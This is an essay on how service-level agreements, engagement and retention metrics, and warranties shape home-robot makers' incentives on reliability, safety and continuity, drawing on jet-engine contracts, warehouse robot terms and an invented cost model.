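# Reliability guarantees and engagement metrics as objectives for makers of home robots

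## The two objectives and how each prices a failure

Home robots do physical or social work in a household. They include vacuum cleaners, talking companions and, most recently, humanoids meant for housework. Their makers have too few engineers to fix every fault at once, and how a maker earns its money affects which faults it fixes first.

Contracts for robots used by businesses often require the maker to deliver a certain level of uptime or output, and to give money back when the robot falls short. Companies that sell devices to households rarely promise this. They more often track how much people use the product, whether they keep subscribing and what they spend later. The two approaches give a maker different objectives, meaning the numbers it tries to improve.

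A plausible hypothesis is that makers replace reliability guarantees with engagement metrics as their objective when robots move from warehouses into homes. The evidence comes from companies' stated aims and from what outsiders infer from their pricing, and these differ in strength. Testing the hypothesis requires knowing which failures each objective gives a maker reason to fix. It also requires examining the failures that both objectives penalize very little, because these include the worst things a robot can do in a home.

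### Contracts for working time

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract that sets a measurable level of service and a remedy if the supplier misses it, usually a service credit that reduces the customer's bill. The usual measure is uptime, the share of agreed operating time in which a machine can work. For example, a hotel might rent a delivery robot for 300 hours a month at $2,000, with 99% uptime promised and a credit of a tenth of the fee if the supplier falls short. If the robot is out of order for six of those hours, uptime is 98% and the hotel pays $1,800.

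A reliability guarantee depends heavily on what it counts as a failure. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)*, a guide for customers of its cloud services, describes an SLA as conditional commitments and says that customers get no compensation for a problem outside the documented definition of downtime. The same is true of robot companies' contracts.

Customers of the American company Boston Dynamics manage their robot fleets with software called Orbit. *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2024) sets a credit of 10% of the quarter's fee when uptime drops below 99%, and 20% when it drops below 95%. In a 90-day quarter, the cloud service can be unreachable for 21.6 hours before any credit is due, and for 108 hours before the larger credit applies. Between those two points, the credit does not increase with the length of the outage. Scheduled maintenance, network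 failures at the customer's site and anything else beyond the company's control do not count as downtime. To receive a credit, a customer has to report the problem within 24 hours of noticing it and then file a claim with logs attached. The guarantee covers only the software, so a robot with a broken leg does not lower the uptime figure.

Cobalt AI's *Customer Terms of Service* (2024), which cover robots that patrol a customer's buildings, give credits for slow responses to faults. When a robot breaks down completely, Cobalt must reply within an hour and, if the problem lasts more than one business day, send a technician. For each response time it misses, Cobalt credits the customer one day's fee, up to ten days' fees a month. Relay Robotics' *Terms of Service* (2023), which cover indoor delivery robots, do not guarantee availability. Once a fault has been with Relay's engineers for a day,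 the customer earns a free day for each full day the robot is out of action, but Relay adds those days to the end of the contract and does not reduce its invoices in the meantime.

So the same label can cover payment for an unreachable server, a late technician or a whole lost day. The company owes nothing under any of these agreements for a single botched task, such as a parcel left at the wrong door. These are standard terms, and a large customer may well negotiate better ones. The evidence on whether such clauses make machines break down less comes from jet engines and warehouse robots.

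### Counting use and return

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, such as daily interactions or minutes of conversation. Retention is the share of customers still using or paying for a product after a given time. Suppose 1,000 households subscribe to a tidying robot in January. If they give 6,000 commands a day in total, engagement is six commands per household per day. If 850 of them are still paying in July, six-month retention is 85%.

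Both measures spread through web software. In *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010), Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu of Google listed uptime alongside page views, latency, weekly users and earnings as metrics that companies already tracked. They thought these too crude to show whether a change had made a product better for users, and proposed additional metrics that included engagement and retention. For Gmail, the team chose the percentage of active users who had opened their mail on five or more days in the past week, which strongly predicted longer-term retention. Frequent use may or may not predict retention for a home robot.

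Rodden and colleagues acknowledged that counts of use can mislead. Page views may rise because people like a feature, or because a confusing interface makes them click around looking for a way out. The number of weekly users can in theory rise even if all of the previous week's users have left. Counts of a robot's use can mislead in the same way. If an owner has to give an instruction three times because the robot misheard it, the log records three interactions instead of one.

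They also remarked that engagement may mean little in a workplace, where people use a product because their job requires it. This partly explains why the choice of objective depends on the customer. A warehouse picker does not choose whether to work beside the robot, so the maker can't judge its quality from her hours with it. People at home can choose not to use a robot.

### Reliability, safety and continuity

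A robot that loads the dishwasher is reliable if the dishes end up in the machine and safe if nobody gets hurt in the process. It has continuity if the maker keeps supplying the software, parts and servers it needs. When an owner says the robot "works", she usually means that it loads the dishes, but others can easily take her to mean that it is also safe and will stay supported.

Engineers have long confused reliability with safety. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for some four decades, lists this among the field's main misconceptions in a column for *Communications of the ACM*. An accident can happen even when every component does exactly what its designers specified, usually because of how the components interact. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood. In her simplest example, a gun fired in an empty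 desert, away from the shooter, is reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe and just as reliable. She also cites the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it.

The gun example also applies to robots that move from one setting to another. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), for its four-legged industrial robot, bar any "unstructured use in the home" and warn against use near children, except as the documentation allows. Spot's motors would work just as well in a kitchen, but different people would be near it, and they might not understand what it could do.

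Companies already cover breakdowns and injuries in separate clauses. If a leased Spot has a defect, the customer's remedy is repair or replacement, or ending the lease if neither happens within thirty days. If a defect injures a third party, a different clause requires Boston Dynamics to defend the customer against the claim and compensate it, provided the defect was the only cause. Another clause caps the company's total liability to the customer at the last twelve months' payments. Relay Robotics also covers bodily injury in an indemnity, separate from its free days. Outside the contract, product liability law covers injuries by making producers pay for harm caused by defective products.

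The agreements promise less about continuity. Cobalt AI does not commit to developing updates beyond those needed to meet its repair obligations. Relay reserves the right to suspend all or part of its service on several grounds, including when it reasonably believes this is necessary to limit its liability. Even a customer who receives every credit due under either agreement has no assurance that the software will improve.

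### What strong pay for one task does to the others

A well-known piece of economic theory gives a reason to expect safety and continuity to get worse under a contract that pays for reliability and little else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the relation between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it. Earlier models mostly gave the agent a single task and asked how far pay should depend on results, when results are partly luck and the agent dislikes risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others, so pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

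One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covered, and argued that a fixed salary would do less damage. Piece rates cause a similar problem in factories. Workers paid by the unit may make more units of lower quality or, where someone checks quality, wear out the machines they share.

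In the simplest version the agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. The best reward per unit of measured result is then

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly effort on each task gets harder for the agent as he does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and s² is the noise in the measurement, which together weaken the case for any incentive.

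When the tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ in the numerator is positive and the reward for the measured task should shrink. The more valuable the unmeasured task is, the more the reward should shrink, and it can fall to zero or below even though the measured task is worth doing. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a strong reward for the measured task becomes more attractive.

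Whether reliability and safety compete matters a great deal for robots. Sometimes they don't, as when a better camera helps a robot both find the plate and avoid the toddler. A maker that buys the camera to save on credits may then improve safety without intending to. They compete when a team has one month before a software release and can spend it either on a fault that halts the robot twice a week or on a hazard that nobody has encountered yet.

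Holmstrom and Milgrom also compared building contracts for homes and businesses. Commercial construction contracts commonly include a penalty or bonus for finishing on time, but home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are frequent and miserable for the people living there. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify quality and check it. A homeowner wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice as well as speed, and has no way to write those into a formula.

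They proved the point for an extreme case in which the job is worthless without the part that cannot be measured. A contractor on a fixed fee will willingly do some work and divide his effort between tasks as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, the contractor will attend only to speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. They conceded that another explanation for the lack of speed bonuses is plausible, which is that home projects change so often that a deadline clause would soon lapse.

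Applied to home robots, the argument suggests that the absence of uptime guarantees could be sensible, and need not show that makers care less about households. A family cannot easily measure how gently a robot moves around a grandparent, and a heavy penalty on downtime might lead the maker to neglect that gentleness in order to get the laundry done on time. This extrapolation is weak in one respect, because a contractor has a fixed number of hours, while a company can hire a second team. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports this objection, since it recommends giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. It also suggests that where performance is hard to measure, a principal can restrict what the agent may do instead of paying for results.

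### An invented robot

Some arithmetic shows how large these effects could be. The robot in it and all its numbers are invented.

A maker rents out a household robot that occasionally stops working and needs help. With no spending on reliability, it stops ten times a year. If the maker spends x dollars a year per robot on reliability, the number of stoppages falls to 10·exp(−x/200). Each additional dollar has less effect: the first prevents a twentieth of a stoppage, but once the robot is down to two stoppages a year, another dollar prevents only a hundredth of one. The maker chooses x to minimize its total cost, which is x plus its loss per stoppage times the number of stoppages.

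If each stoppage costs the maker L dollars, the maker will keep spending to reduce stoppages until one more dollar spent saves only one dollar. At that point, there are 200/L stoppages and the maker has spent 200·ln(L/20) dollars. If L is below $20, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, so the maker spends nothing.

If the maker owes the customer a $100 service credit per stoppage, it spends about $322 a year and stoppages fall to 2. If there is no credit and the maker cares only about retention, with each customer worth $3,000 in future margin, the effect depends on how strongly customers react to a stoppage.

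| What a stoppage costs the maker | Loss per stoppage | Yearly spending on reliability | Stoppages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service credit | $100 | about $322 | 2 |
| A 2% higher chance that the customer cancels | $60 | about $220 | about 3.3 |
| A 0.5% higher chance that the customer cancels | $15 | $0 | 10 |

Retention can therefore give a maker about two-thirds as strong an incentive to prevent stoppages as the credit does, or none at all, depending on whether the chance of cancellation per stoppage exceeds 0.67%. It will exceed that threshold if customers notice failures, blame the maker for them and have alternatives, but not if they assume that all robots get stuck. Higher spending is not always better. If a stoppage does only $10 of harm to the household, a $100 credit leads the maker to spend $322 a year to prevent $80 of harm.

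A cap on credits can remove the maker's financial reason to spend on reliability. At its best level of spending, the maker pays $322 for reliability and $200 in credits, or $522 in all, compared with $1,000 in credits if it does nothing. If the contract limits credits to $400 a year, doing nothing costs only $400, so the maker does nothing and the robot goes back to ten stoppages. Cobalt AI's limit of ten days' credit a month is a cap of this general kind, though it may well be too high to have this effect.

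The maker can count on the $3,000 only if it expects to stay in business and keep earning from the customer. If the expected margin falls below $1,000, because a rival has arrived or investors have lost patience, even the customers who react at the 2% rate no longer justify any spending on reliability. Retention therefore gives a company reason to support a product only while its customers are worth keeping, and that reason weakens when owners most need the support.

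Both objectives underprice injuries. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of badly hurting someone, at a cost of $2 million in medical care, lost earnings and suffering. The expected harm is $200 a year per robot, as much as the maker in the first row pays out in credits. But the reliability guarantee counts an accident as one stoppage, which earns a $100 credit, so the maker expects to pay only one cent a year per robot for injuries. Under the retention objective, the maker expects to lose 30 cents a year per robot, even if an injured family is certain to cancel.

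The 30-cent figure leaves out the fact that news of an accident would presumably spread. One injury would have to drive away about 667 households, at $3,000 each, for the maker's loss to equal the harm. A widely reported accident might do that to a famous brand, but one settled quietly out of court would not. A maker that relies on its reputation therefore has some reason to keep accidents quiet.

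### When the safe thing to do is stop

So far safety has merely gone unpaid. Some uptime clauses go further and put a price on caution itself.

A protective stop is a halt that a robot makes because it detects a possible danger. The *Lexicon of Collaborative Robot Terminology* from Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, describes it as an orderly end to motion for safety, after which an operator only has to restore power to the motors. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, distinguishes several kinds of stop. The most abrupt cuts power immediately and brakes the joints as fast as possible, even if the arm leaves its path. The company uses it when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls develop a fault. Gentler stops keep the arm on its path and either cut the power afterwards or leave it on.

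While the robot stands still, it could be considered "able to work" because it is in perfect order and doing what its designers wanted, or unable to work because it is producing nothing. A half-minute halt would earn no credit under the three SLAs described above, since they count lost connections, late responses and whole days. The maker would have to pay for the halt under a contract that counts every idle minute or guarantees a number of completed tasks.

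The maker of the invented robot can choose a more cautious setting that halves the chance of injury and so avoids $100 of expected harm a year. The setting adds four protective stops a year, each a minor interruption that costs the household perhaps a dollar. Anyone who counted all the costs would choose it. But if each of those stops counts as a stoppage, the maker owes another $400 in credits and saves only half a cent on accidents, so it has a strong reason to keep the less cautious setting.

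Engineers who work with factory robots expect to trade some efficiency for safety. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that complying with safety standards often reduces efficiency. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the loss. The researchers recorded laser scans and robot movements while a robot built ten motors with workers nearby, then replayed the recording under different stopping rules and added up the downtime each would have caused. Their benchmark rule, modelled on common industrial practice, stopped the robot immediately whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table. They concluded that three-dimensional sensing can support tighter zones with fewer unnecessary stops, though they did not attempt to certify the system as safe.

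That result matters for the incentive argument because it shows that a maker has honest ways to lose less time to stops. It can teach the robot to tell a hand from a passing sleeve. It can also rearrange the work. The scheduling method in the 2025 paper predicts how much each available task would slow the robot, given what the person beside it is doing, and picks the one that slows it least, without changing the safety settings. A penalty on protective stops rewards these improvements, but it equally rewards loosening the threshold, which is cheaper.

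Experience with ordinary machinery suggests that people under pressure to produce take shortcuts on safety. In a 2006 German report described by DGUV, the country's statutory accident insurance association, about 1,000 experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily bypassed protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, for instance to speed up work. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports a later survey that put the share at more than a quarter and found a link between managers' tolerance of tampering and accidents. Those who tampered were users of the machines. A robot maker that answers for injuries in court may be more careful, but it has the same motive to take shortcuts.

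The obvious fix is to leave protective stops out of the downtime count. The international standard for industrial robots already treats emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions, according to the summary of iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. But with that exemption, the maker would face no penalty for protective stops, and could ship a robot that freezes at every shadow or log a software fault as a safety event. *PRO-MIND* (2024), a study by Marta Lorenzini, Arash Ajoudani and colleagues at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa, warns that an overly conservative robot can frustrate the people who work with it and reduce output unnecessarily.

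*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a better order of operations to set the size of the invisible field around a robot arm that triggers a stop when someone enters it. A larger field lets the arm move faster, because it has more room to halt in time, but it also causes more stops. For each permitted field size, the method first works out the highest speed that the safety rule allows. It then replays recorded foot traffic, counts the stops each field would have caused, and chooses the field that loses the least working time to stops and slow running combined. The method counts stops as lost time, but it can't reduce that loss by breaking the speed limit. This is a small instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to restrict the agent where paying for results would go wrong.

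The problem would remain if a retention target replaced the uptime clause. A customer who finds the robot motionless in the hallway may not know whether it broke down or stopped to avoid the cat. If she is equally likely to cancel in either case, the cautious setting's four extra stops cost the maker $60 a year when customers are patient and $240 when they are not, while saving it 15 cents on injuries.

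## Jet engines and warehouse robots: contracts that pay for uptime

Under a time-and-materials contract for engine maintenance, an airline pays the supplier, often the engine's maker, for the parts and labour used in each workshop visit. Under a performance-based contract, it pays for the hours the engine works or for results. Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, sells a well-known version under the trademark Power by the Hour. The airline pays a set fee for every hour its aircraft fly, with a minimum number of hours each quarter, and Rolls-Royce does not bill separately for each repair.

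An engine supplier profits from repairs under a time-and-materials contract but pays for them under an hourly contract. Suppose the supplier spends $1.5 million on a workshop visit and, under time and materials, bills the airline $2 million. Preventing that visit would lose the supplier $500,000 in profit. Under the hourly contract, preventing it would save the supplier $1.5 million, and the engine would keep earning fees during the weeks it would have spent in the workshop. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the aerospace industry earns about seven times as much from parts and service over an aircraft's life as from selling the aircraft, so most suppliers long preferred time and materials.

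An airline mainly wants a working engine whenever it needs one. A supplier can provide this by making engines fail less often or by keeping more spares, the choice in the title of Kim, Cohen and Netessine's *Reliability or Inventory?* (2007). Economic models predicted that paying suppliers by the hour would make them invest more in reliability. Testing this required maintenance records for the same engines under both kinds of contract, which companies rarely share.

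### The Rolls-Royce records

Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, estimated that engines were 25–40% more reliable under performance-based contracts than under time-and-materials contracts. The abstract identifies the company only as a major engine manufacturer, but a 2009 draft names Rolls-Royce and describes the data.

The draft covers removals of engines from aircraft between July 2002 and July 2007, for five engine models that had customers on both types of contract. The sample contained 763 engines, 62 customers and 1,076 removals, and 79% of the engines were on performance-based contracts. The researchers measured reliability as the average flying hours between removals. They had no records from before July 2002, so they estimated each engine's earlier flying hours from how much it flew afterwards.

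Engines on performance-based contracts averaged 3,369 hours between removals, compared with 3,712 for those on time-and-materials contracts. After adjusting for engine model and age, they still averaged 255 fewer hours, though that difference could have been due to chance.

However, the airlines had chosen their own contracts, and those that expected heavy use or frequent trouble had more reason to want an hourly price. Suppose that under time-and-materials contracts, engines would last 3,000 hours between removals at airlines that run them hard and 4,000 hours at other airlines, and that a performance-based contract adds 800 hours to any engine. If only the airlines that run their engines hard choose the performance-based contract, their engines average 3,800 hours, compared with 4,000 at the other airlines, so the contract appears to do harm.

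Assigning contracts at random would solve the problem, but airlines don't let researchers do that. Guajardo and colleagues used a two-stage model, with one equation for reliability and another for the choice of contract:

hours between removals = (effects of engine model and age) + δ·P + ε

P = 1 if (effects of engine model and fleet size) + υ > 0, and otherwise P = 0

P is 1 for an engine on a performance-based contract, and δ is the contract's effect in flying hours. The records leave out some influences, such as how roughly an airline treats its engines. The term ε stands for the unrecorded influences on flying hours, and υ stands for those on the choice of contract. Fleet size helps predict the contract, because the median customer on performance-based contracts had nine engines and the median time-and-materials customer had two. An airline with two engines that chose a performance-based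 contract anyway probably had an unrecorded reason to want one, which means a high υ. If engines with a high υ also tend to need removal early, ε and υ are negatively correlated, and a simple comparison of the two contract types mistakes the effect of customers' habits for an effect of the contract.

The estimated correlation was −0.46, and correcting for it reversed the result. The contract was now estimated to add 790 flying hours between removals, about a fifth of the time-and-materials average. This estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 32 to 1,548 hours after allowing for similarities among engines at the same airline. Other versions of the model gave effects between 391 and 887 hours, several of which were not statistically significant with the same allowance.

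The estimated gain rose from 10–25% in the draft to 25–40% in the published version, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even the direction depends on assuming that fleet size is unrelated to unrecorded differences between airlines. If large airlines also employ better mechanics, the mechanics account for some of the 790 hours. The researchers had no data from before and after an airline switched contracts, which would have allowed a better test. They also left out engines that nobody removed during the five years. Rolls-Royce, which sells performance-based contracts, supplied the data and some of the funding. Still, the study is direct evidence from real contracts that paying for working hours can make a machine break down less.

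The published results are consistent with two mechanisms, more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each maintenance event. In the draft, the researchers had suggested that redesigning the product might be the supplier's most important way to improve reliability, but their method could easily miss this. They compared engines of the same model, so a redesign that reached every engine of that model would improve both groups equally. The study therefore suggests that hourly pay makes a supplier maintain its machines better, but leaves open whether it leads to better designs. The difference matters for home robots because a technician's visit costs far more relative to the price of a vacuum cleaner than to that of a jet engine.

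Time between removals is also a poor measure of safety. It rises when engines last longer, but it would also rise if a supplier left a doubtful engine on the wing. More frequent scheduled maintenance is evidence against the second explanation, and engines have to come off for mandatory checks at set intervals whatever the contract.

American defence contracts provide weaker evidence. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Defense Department has required widespread use of performance-based contracts for new equipment since 2004. The draft by Guajardo and colleagues cites a review of Navy data that found some evidence that one such contract may have improved availability and reliability. It also cites a 2008 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found that many programme offices had limited cost data and that the available data showed mixed results. The military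 usually has all its equipment of one type on the same kind of contract at any given time, so researchers have no comparison group.

Performance pay can also change which customers a supplier accepts. In a study of nonprofit treatment programmes for substance abuse, performance-based contracts gave providers an incentive to select less severe patients. A robot supplier could likewise raise its uptime without improving its robots by accepting only buildings with flat floors and good lighting.

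### What robot suppliers put in writing

Robots as a service means renting robots for a recurring fee that includes maintenance and support. As with the hourly engine contract, the supplier pays for repairs and so has a reason to prevent them. But the customer may still have to pay the fee while a robot is out of service. Locus Robotics licenses its warehouse robots to each site regardless of how much the site uses them. It has targets for uptime and response times, but these do little for a customer unless missing them has a consequence. RobotLAB, an American robot supplier, charges three months' fees to customers who end a rental early, and requires them to pay for the whole first year.

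A service-level agreement for hardware can promise very little. PhotoRobot, a Czech company, makes turntables and robotic arms for photographing goods sold in online shops. Its hardware agreement, last edited in December 2025, covers most of what a robot buyer would want to know, although these machines aren't warehouse robots.

| Clause | What PhotoRobot's hardware agreement provides |
|---|---|
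| What counts as a failure | Four levels, from a robot that cannot operate at all to a cosmetic defect; no definition of downtime |
| First response | Within 24 hours for the worst failures, 48 hours for major ones, 3 business days for minor ones and 5 for cosmetic defects |
| Diagnosis | Remote, starting within 48 hours for the worst failures |
| Repair | No guaranteed time for repairs, replacements or delivery of parts; the customer normally installs the part |
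| Exclusions | On-site repairs, belts, bearings and other wearing parts, overloading, and problems in the production environment |
| Remedy | No service credits and no liability for lost production |
| Changes | PhotoRobot may change the agreement, and changes take effect when it publishes them |

A shop whose robot breaks down on Monday morning should hear from PhotoRobot by Tuesday morning and begin remote diagnosis by Wednesday. If the robot needs a new bearing, the shop gets a quote for the part, waits for it to arrive and installs it. The robot could stand idle for a month without PhotoRobot breaking the agreement.

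PhotoRobot's separate agreement for its cloud software is closer to an uptime guarantee. It defines downtime and a monthly uptime percentage, but excludes emergency maintenance, maintenance announced a day ahead and failures of the customer's internet connection. Boston Dynamics also gives uptime credits only for its software. One likely reason is that a supplier controls its own servers but not the conditions in customers' buildings, such as dust that collects on a robot's sensors.

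MiR, a Danish maker of mobile robots for factories and warehouses, offered four levels of service in 2024. At the top level it responded to requests within two hours and came to the site within 24 hours, while at the bottom level it did both only as availability allowed. Customers on the upper three levels still paid for spare parts, at a 10–15% discount, so MiR could earn money from a breakdown, much like an engine supplier that is paid for time and materials.

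Neither PhotoRobot nor Boston Dynamics guarantees the uptime of its hardware in these standard terms, even to businesses. This weakens the hypothesis that makers abandon reliability guarantees when they move into homes, because there may be fewer guarantees to abandon than the hypothesis implies.

### Suppliers that stake money on performance

Some suppliers say they tie payment to how reliably their machines run. TGW, which builds automated warehouse systems, says it keeps them ready to run at least 98% of the time, or 98.5% under some contracts. At a warehouse that runs 96 hours a week, 98% allows nearly two hours of downtime a week. TGW says it often agrees to a penalty for falling short, and that some contracts also include a bonus for exceeding the target.

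TGW calculates availability using a 1989 European standard that weights each component by its importance to the warehouse's output. A conveyor that is the only route between two zones might have a weight of 100%, so if it fails for an hour in that 96-hour week, availability falls by about one percentage point. One shuttle among thousands might have a weight of 0.0001% and could be out of order all week with almost no effect. This weighting makes sense for output, but it would be a bad way to measure danger, because a shuttle with a faulty brake could badly injure a technician while barely changing the availability figure.

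In November 2023, Vecna Robotics, a maker of self-driving forklifts, announced a broader guarantee. Its page *Performance Guarantee* offers to guarantee whatever the customer wants from automation, including uptime, throughput, completed tasks or miles travelled, as long as Vecna can measure it. Contracts tie financial incentives to the targets. In Robotics 24/7's *Vecna Robotics Offers Performance Guarantee to Accelerate Adoption of Warehouse Automation*, chief executive Craig Malloy presented the guarantee as a replacement for the standard service-level agreement. Both companies are describing their own products to potential buyers, so a record of the penalties they had paid would be better evidence.

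A large buyer can also make its purchase depend on performance. Symbotic (2025) reported in a securities filing that Walmart's commitment to buy Symbotic's automated pickup and delivery systems depends on the systems meeting defined performance metrics.

GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, reached a similar arrangement for humanoid robots with the robot maker Apptronik in November 2026. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots as a service over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. They will first test the robots in working warehouses, beginning in 2027. They will judge each use of the robot against targets they have agreed on for productivity, safety and operations, and the larger rollout depends on meeting those targets.

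The plan for 1,000 robots is thus conditional. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), describes the agreement as a letter of intent. It reports that Apollo reached 96% of the human benchmark in warehouse tests such as assembling kits of parts, and that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, had earlier told investors that humanoids had not yet produced a clear return. GXO also has other suppliers. It has used Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit since 2023, and Peachey (2026), in *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, reported in October that GXO was adding Agility's robots at two more American sites.

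Making safety a condition of a large order gives Apptronik a much stronger reason to care about it than a service credit would. But a trial is unlikely to reveal rare accidents. If 20 robots worked for a year with the hypothetical robot's injury risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of even one serious injury would be 0.2%, or about 2% if the robots were ten times as dangerous. The safety targets would therefore need to include more common events, such as near misses, or tests of how the robot responds when someone steps in front of it.

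### How the contracts treat a protective stop

Neither PhotoRobot's hardware agreement nor TGW's description of its guarantee mentions protective stops. How the parties classify such a stop determines whether it costs the supplier money.

At TGW's sites, sensors record each fault to the second, and staff then decide whether it counts against availability. System errors, mechanical failures and reactive maintenance count, but planned maintenance, jammed cartons and an unstable power supply do not. A halt caused by a broken scanner is presumably a mechanical failure. If a robot halts because a worker has stepped in front of it, the equipment is working properly, and there is a good case for not counting the halt. It is harder to classify a halt that occurs because the robot has mistaken a hanging sheet of plastic for a worker.

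The supplier and the customer have opposite interests in these decisions, because TGW is less likely to owe the customer a penalty if it attributes a halt to something outside its equipment. TGW says its staff and the customer's classify faults together. This makes it harder for a supplier to pass off software faults as safety events, because a customer's engineer who has watched the robot freeze in an empty aisle can object.

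A throughput guarantee leaves less room to dispute whether a protective stop counts, since the stop uses up working time whatever its cause. Unless the contract makes an exception, a penalty is therefore more likely to discourage cautious settings than under an availability guarantee like TGW's. GXO and Apptronik will have to deal with this too, since their targets cover both productivity and safety. They could set the productivity target low enough to leave time for stops, or refuse to let good productivity make up for a failed safety test.

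Under PhotoRobot's agreement, a customer could report frequent unnecessary stops as a minor failure and expect an answer within three business days. PhotoRobot would owe no money, so the agreement doesn't discourage caution, but it gives PhotoRobot little reason to prevent unnecessary stops.

### What protects warehouse workers

Commercial contracts leave much of worker protection to other rules. *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements* (2026), a checklist from the law firm Morgan Lewis, has nine headings, including service levels, data, insurance and the movement of goods, but none about injuries to workers.

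Workplace safety law covers those injuries. American employers must legally keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect and fine them. A warehouse operator therefore has a reason to refuse a dangerous robot even if it is productive. Companies also write the law into their purchasing terms; Symbotic's *US Terms & Conditions (English)* require its suppliers to follow OSHA and accident-prevention rules. A family using its own robot has no employer required to assess the hazards before the robot is switched on, and workplace inspectors will not visit.

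MiR's *Safety functions overview* uses a measure for safety equipment from the technical standard EN ISO 13849-1, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is a fault that would prevent the robot from stopping when someone pressed the button. If the probability were one in a million per hour, 1,000 robots running around the clock would develop about nine such faults a year. These faults would not reduce uptime, because a robot can keep working with a broken emergency stop.

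When someone presses the emergency button on a MiR warehouse robot, spring-applied brakes engage. To restart it, a person has to release every emergency button and press another button on the robot. A maker can build the same functions into a home robot.

But the functions need upkeep. MiR's *Periodic maintenance tasks for operators* calls for operators to press every emergency stop button once a quarter and check that the restart button lights up. They must also inspect the 3D cameras for cracks and scratches, because a neglected camera can make the robot steer around obstacles that do not exist or miss real ones. Few households are likely to keep such a schedule, and a toddler or visiting grandparent will have had no training. Training does not guarantee safe use either, since the German surveys found that people often bypassed protective devices on machines at work.

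Business buyers can also bargain. Morgan Lewis advises them to settle whether a robot's error counts the same as an employee's, whether a cloud outage excuses the supplier, and what help they will get switching systems when the contract ends. That help matters because robot companies' standard terms barely protect continuity. Not every business will negotiate this carefully. According to Automated Warehouse's *Robots as a Service*, companies often decide faster when they rent robots because an operations manager controls the budget, which may leave less time for legal review. But a company of GXO's size can demand trials, compare suppliers and walk away from a 1,000-robot order, while a household usually has to accept the maker's terms or do without the robot.

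A household that buys cleaning by the hour gives the supplier some of the same incentive as a jet-engine contract, because the supplier earns nothing from a robot that cannot clean. The household would still need someone to check safety parts such as the brakes.

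## Robot vacuums: a one-time sale with a warranty

The American company iRobot launched the Roomba robot vacuum in September 2002 and has sold more than 50 million of them, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*, a summary of the company's bankruptcy. The Chinese maker Roborock reports that it shipped 5.8 million robot vacuums in 2025 and had 17.7% of the world market, which implies that all makers shipped about 33 million.

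Most households buy a robot vacuum outright, with a warranty that typically lasts a year or two, and may later buy filters and brushes. The maker does not promise any uptime, and it earns little or nothing extra when the robot runs every day instead of once a month. Robot vacuums are the most common home robot, but they do not fit the hypothesis that makers replace reliability guarantees with engagement metrics when they enter the home, because makers have mostly sold them with neither.

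### Warranty claims, returns and reviews

A warranty is a promise to repair, replace or refund a product that fails within a stated period. It gives the maker a reason to prevent failures, but only those that happen before it expires. Suppose a robot sells for $500, a replacement costs the maker $200 and the warranty lasts one year. A better motor adds $3 to the cost of each robot and cuts first-year failures from 6% to 4%. The motor saves the maker $4 per robot in replacements, so the maker uses it. A better battery connector also adds $3, and cuts third-year failures from 20% to 10%. That would save owners an average of $50 each on new robots, but it saves the maker nothing in warranty claims.

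Returns give the maker a reason to fix faults that a warranty may not cover. A robot that jams on the fringe of a rug may not count as defective under the warranty, but its owner can often return it in the first few weeks. Prospective buyers then read about the problem in reviews, so a visible fault can cost the maker far more than one refund. Reviewers mostly test new robots, though, and by the time a connector fails in its third year, the maker is probably selling a different model. A maker that hopes to sell the same household its next vacuum still has some reason to prevent these later failures.

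All of this depends on owners noticing the fault. They notice a dirty floor, but not that a stranger could open the robot's camera.

### Two accounts of what a warranty does

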